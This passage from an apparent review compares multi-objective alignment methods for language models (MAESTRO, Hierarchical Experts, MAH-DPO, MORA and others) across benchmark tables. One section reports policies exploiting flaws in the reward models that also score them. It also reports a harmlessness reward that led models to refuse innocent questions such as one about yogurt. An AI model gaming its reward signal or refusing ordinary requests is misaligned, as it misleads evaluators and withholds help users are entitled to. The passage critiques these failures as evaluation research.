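Measured resource use roughly matches these counts. In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) aligned Llama-2-7B with three objectives. Running MOD took 3.1 times the resources of running a single model, while rewarded soups and MODPO took no more than a single model. The paper lists no training resources for rewarded soups or MOD because it assumes the specialist models are already trained.

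Lee and colleagues did count that training. On BeaverTails with two objectives, MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU-hours, rewarded soups 18.53 and eleven MORLHF runs 101.94. Each MORLHF run took about 9.3 GPU-hours, so MAESTRO uses about as much computation as one ordinary run and saves computation because it needs only one. Rewards-in-Context took 20.12 GPU-hours, slightly more than the soups, although its inventors had measured it at a quarter of the soups' computation. Training computation, like decoding speed, varies a great deal with the implementation.

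### MAESTRO, Hierarchical Experts and MAH-DPO

The next table compares MAESTRO with four alternatives to MORLHF that need less compute, with results averaged over five runs. The objectives are harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, and summary quality and faithfulness on TL;DR.

| Method | BeaverTails: hypervolume | BeaverTails: lowest weighted reward | TL;DR: hypervolume | TL;DR: mean inner product |
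|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.65 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 0.60 |

MAESTRO leads on BeaverTails by several times the variation between runs, but it is level with Bone Soups on TL;DR. Panacea ranks last on TL;DR by hypervolume but first by mean inner product.

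Lee and colleagues give only plots for HH-RLHF, in which MAESTRO has the outermost front. MAESTRO matched or beat MORLHF, which should in theory be the upper limit, so the MORLHF runs probably stopped short of their optimum.

Hierarchical Experts also builds on single-objective models. It compresses what each one learned into a low-rank adapter, merges these adapters to make others for mixed objectives, and trains small routers to choose among them all for each input. Li and colleagues tested it on 14 objectives against 15 baselines. It beat soups and MOD at every balance of objectives, and beat Rewards-in-Context in five of seven two-objective comparisons.

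In a five-objective test on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, Hierarchical Experts averaged 62.1 at equal weights, compared with 61.1 for Rewards-in-Context, 60.0 for MOD and 58.2 for soups. When two of the objectives had three times the weight of the others, Rewards-in-Context had a slightly higher weighted average than MOD, 54.0 to 53.8. MOD had the higher plain average, 60.5 to 59.6, but that average ignores the requested weights.

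Hierarchical Experts had its weakest result on the best-known conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked for both on HelpSteer2, a dataset it had not trained on, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the untrained model. Five of the baselines scored higher than Hierarchical Experts, with the best at 0.95.

MAH-DPO gives one network a separate output layer for each objective, trains each layer with its own DPO loss, and mixes their predictions when generating text. With two output layers, this adds about 13% to response time and 7% to memory, so it is much cheaper to run than MOD. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback:

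| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| Soup of DPO models | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 1.15 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| PPO on the summed reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |
| MAH-DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |

PPO raised helpfulness the most but pushed honesty and truthfulness below the base model's levels. Shen and colleagues take this as a reason to keep objectives separate during training. However, MODPO also optimises a weighted sum, and it improved all three qualities and beat PPO on the sum of the scores. The problem may therefore be this PPO run, or how the researchers normalised the rewards before adding them, rather than summing itself.

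MAH-DPO's advantage also shrank when the objectives conflicted. On 7,500 pairs where helpfulness and honesty favoured different responses, it scored 0.612 for helpfulness and 0.353 for honesty, compared with 0.613 and 0.339 for MODPO and 0.607 and 0.350 for the soup. MAH-DPO's scores varied by about 0.01 between runs.

### Where the rankings agree and conflict

The next table comes from *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They introduced MORA, which rewrites the training prompts, and compared it with other methods on a Llama 3 model.

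| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Soup of DPO models | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MOD | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

(The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67%, but these two scores average 87.8%.)

MOD generally beats rewarded soups, in the paper that introduced it and in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. Bone Soups beats rewarded soups in both papers that compare them. MODPO beats rewarded soups in the last two tables, but Li and colleagues found that MODPO fell well short of Hierarchical Experts on BeaverTails.

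The ranking of Rewards-in-Context varies between benchmarks. In the MAESTRO experiments, it ranked below rewarded soups on BeaverTails and above them on TL;DR. Li and colleagues ranked it above rewarded soups on HelpSteer, as did Tan and colleagues on HH-RLHF. Tests with the same name can also differ. The "BeaverTails" task in the Hierarchical Experts paper uses 10,000 examples from a related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and different reward models from the MAESTRO paper.

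When Lee and colleagues retrained MO-ODPO, its responses barely changed with the weights given to the objectives, while Huang and colleagues ranked it near the top. These results may not conflict, because Huang and colleagues' table reports only one balance between objectives for each method, and a model whose responses don't change with the weights could still do well.

MAESTRO, Hierarchical Experts, MAH-DPO, MORA and Pareto-Lenient Consensus each come first in the paper that proposed them. None of these five papers tests f-DPO, χPO, TDPO, MaxMin-RLHF or group-robust DPO, so their results cannot be used to rank all ten methods.

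### When the judge is also the target

Lee et al. and Li et al. used the same two public reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both built on GPT-2-large. They trained policies on these models' rewards and then scored the policies with the same models, so a method that exploits a flaw in a reward model gets a higher score for it.

Lee and colleagues checked this by rescoring the same responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context fell far behind those of the reinforcement learning methods. This is unsurprising, because Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce particular reward scores.

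The check also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness reward on HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had a high weight, models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model scored these refusals highly, while the new one penalised them. The fault affected every method that Lee and colleagues tested, and Li and colleagues used the same reward, so part of the apparent conflict on HH-RLHF comes from rewarding models for refusing. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where most prompts are harmful and a refusal is usually right.

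Results from Tan and colleagues point the same way. They scored models trained on HH-RLHF with both reward models and DeepSeek-V3.2. (The paper appears to swap the labels of its two single-objective models, so the first column goes by their scores.)

| Model | Harmlessness: reward model | Harmlessness: DeepSeek | Average of both objectives: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for harmlessness | 1.12 | 8.71 | 6.13 |
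| Trained for helpfulness | −1.23 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| Rewarded soup | −0.09 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | −0.10 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 0.18 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

Training for helpfulness alone badly damaged harmlessness according to the reward model, but DeepSeek's harmlessness scores differed by only 0.24 points out of 10. DeepSeek also rated the helpfulness model above both the soup and Rewards-in-Context overall. DeepSeek has its own biases as an AI judge, but the trade-off is weak evidence of a conflict between human values because it nearly disappears when the judge changes.

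The same problem affects comparisons between training and decoding. Shen and colleagues sampled five candidates for each step of a mathematics solution and kept the one that a learned scorer rated highest. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.9%, while the best training method raised it only from 71.1% to 73.5%. These gains are credible because correct answers are easy to verify. For helpfulness, guided decoding reached 0.671 and MAH-DPO reached 0.639, but learned reward models both guided the decoding and scored its results, so its lead could be partly due to over-optimisation.

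### Small models and unequal tuning

The main MAESTRO and Hierarchical Experts experiments used LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023, while the MAH-DPO and MORA experiments used somewhat newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MAESTRO's answers were at most 128 tokens long. Larger models may follow instructions about objective weights much more easily, which would help MAESTRO and MO-ODPO more than soups.

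Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Lee and colleagues partly guarded against this by trying several settings for Panacea and MO-ODPO, and MAESTRO beat Bone Soups at all three learning rates they tested. Li and colleagues added a router to Hierarchical Experts "based on the evaluation result" and used test results to choose a scaling factor for one of its adapters. Both choices may make its scores higher than they would be on new data.

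Comparisons of single-objective DPO variants show how much tuning can matter. *AdaDPO* (2026) uses the best of 16 combinations of learning rate and β for its own method and DPO. AdaDPO scored best on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, DPO won 42.9% of comparisons and AdaDPO 41.5%, a difference within the margin of error. *PORT* (2024) tunes each method separately on GSM8K. DPO solved 58.9% of problems, IPO 56.4%, ORPO (which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning) 55.4%, and KTO (which learns from good-or-bad labels instead of pairs) 54.6%.

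The ranking of the variants also depends on the starting model. In *AlphaDPO* (2024), DPO beats IPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 38.1% to 34.4% when both start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but IPO beats DPO by 18.6% to 17.9% when they start from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Results differ far more between papers than between methods. For DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 24.6%, while *AlphaDPO* reports 38.1%. *FocalPO* (2025), which searches over learning rates for every method, reports about 48%, apparently for the same model. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced TGDPO, measured 40.8% using preference labels from the same reward model as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. That paper's own method beats its DPO baseline by 0.55 points, which means little when the baseline varies by more than 20 points across papers.

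Changing the judge can matter even more. *LSC-DPO* (2026) describes a retest of Llama-3-8B models that the SimPO researchers had trained with several preference methods and released. These models had all improved on their starting model on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but they all scored below it on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

None of these comparisons includes f-DPO, χPO or TDPO. Their reported gains over DPO may therefore partly reflect weak baselines.

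### How much of the trade-off lies in the data?

Lee and colleagues measured conflict directly by checking how often two reward models disagreed about which of two responses was better. Unrelated rewards would disagree half the time. The last row comes from Shen and colleagues, who counted conflicts on UltraFeedback slightly differently.

| Dataset | Objectives | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 74.0% |
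| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 73.9% |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 64.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 61.7% |
| TL;DR | Summary quality and faithfulness | 56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness and honesty | 24.2% |

When two rewards are nearly independent, there is little conflict between them to trade off. If they are unrelated, one response in a hundred is in the top tenth on both, so a sample of 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one such response. A model can learn to favour these responses however the rewards are weighted. This is consistent with the short Pareto fronts on TL;DR. On UltraFeedback, responses that score well on one objective usually score well on the others, so a method can improve all of them without being good at resolving conflicts.

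Huang and colleagues argue that the prompts limit how well a model can do on several objectives at once. When a model answered prompts from a safety dataset, more than 30% of its responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not change the distribution. The unchanged distribution is weak evidence, because more samples from the same model should leave the proportions the same. Their training experiment is more informative. They trained on safety and helpfulness data together, choosing preference pairs from 16, 32 or 64 answers per prompt. The helpfulness win rate was 53–54% each time, although a larger pool should have contained better answers.

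MORA changes the prompts instead:

1. It finds prompts on which the model's answers score poorly for helpfulness.
2. A language model combines each one with a request of a different kind, producing several new prompts.
3. The model being trained answers each new prompt several times. MORA keeps only prompts with both safe and unsafe answers.
4. From these, it picks the prompt with the largest helpfulness gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as a preference pair.

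In the running example, the question about dangerous household chemicals might become a request for a safe cleaning routine that also explains which products to keep apart. A good answer to that request can be both detailed and harmless, whereas with the original question the model mostly has to choose between detail and caution.

Huang and colleagues started with a model trained for helpfulness and 10,000 ordinary safety examples, then added up to 5,000 MORA examples. The helpfulness win rate rose steadily to 73%, and over 97% of responses to harmful requests stayed harmless. Prompt rewriting probably contributed more to the helpfulness than to the safety. In the experiment with 16 sampled answers, DPO without rewritten prompts reached 99.5% harmlessness but only a 54% helpfulness win rate.

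MORA does not remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness on dangerous questions. Its evaluation measured safety on harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones, so a model could in principle score 100% on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the ordinary ones. A loss of helpfulness on this test means the model has become too cautious on ordinary requests, which better training data can fix. BeaverTails scores both qualities on the same prompts, which are often harmful, so some of its trade-off would remain even with perfect data.
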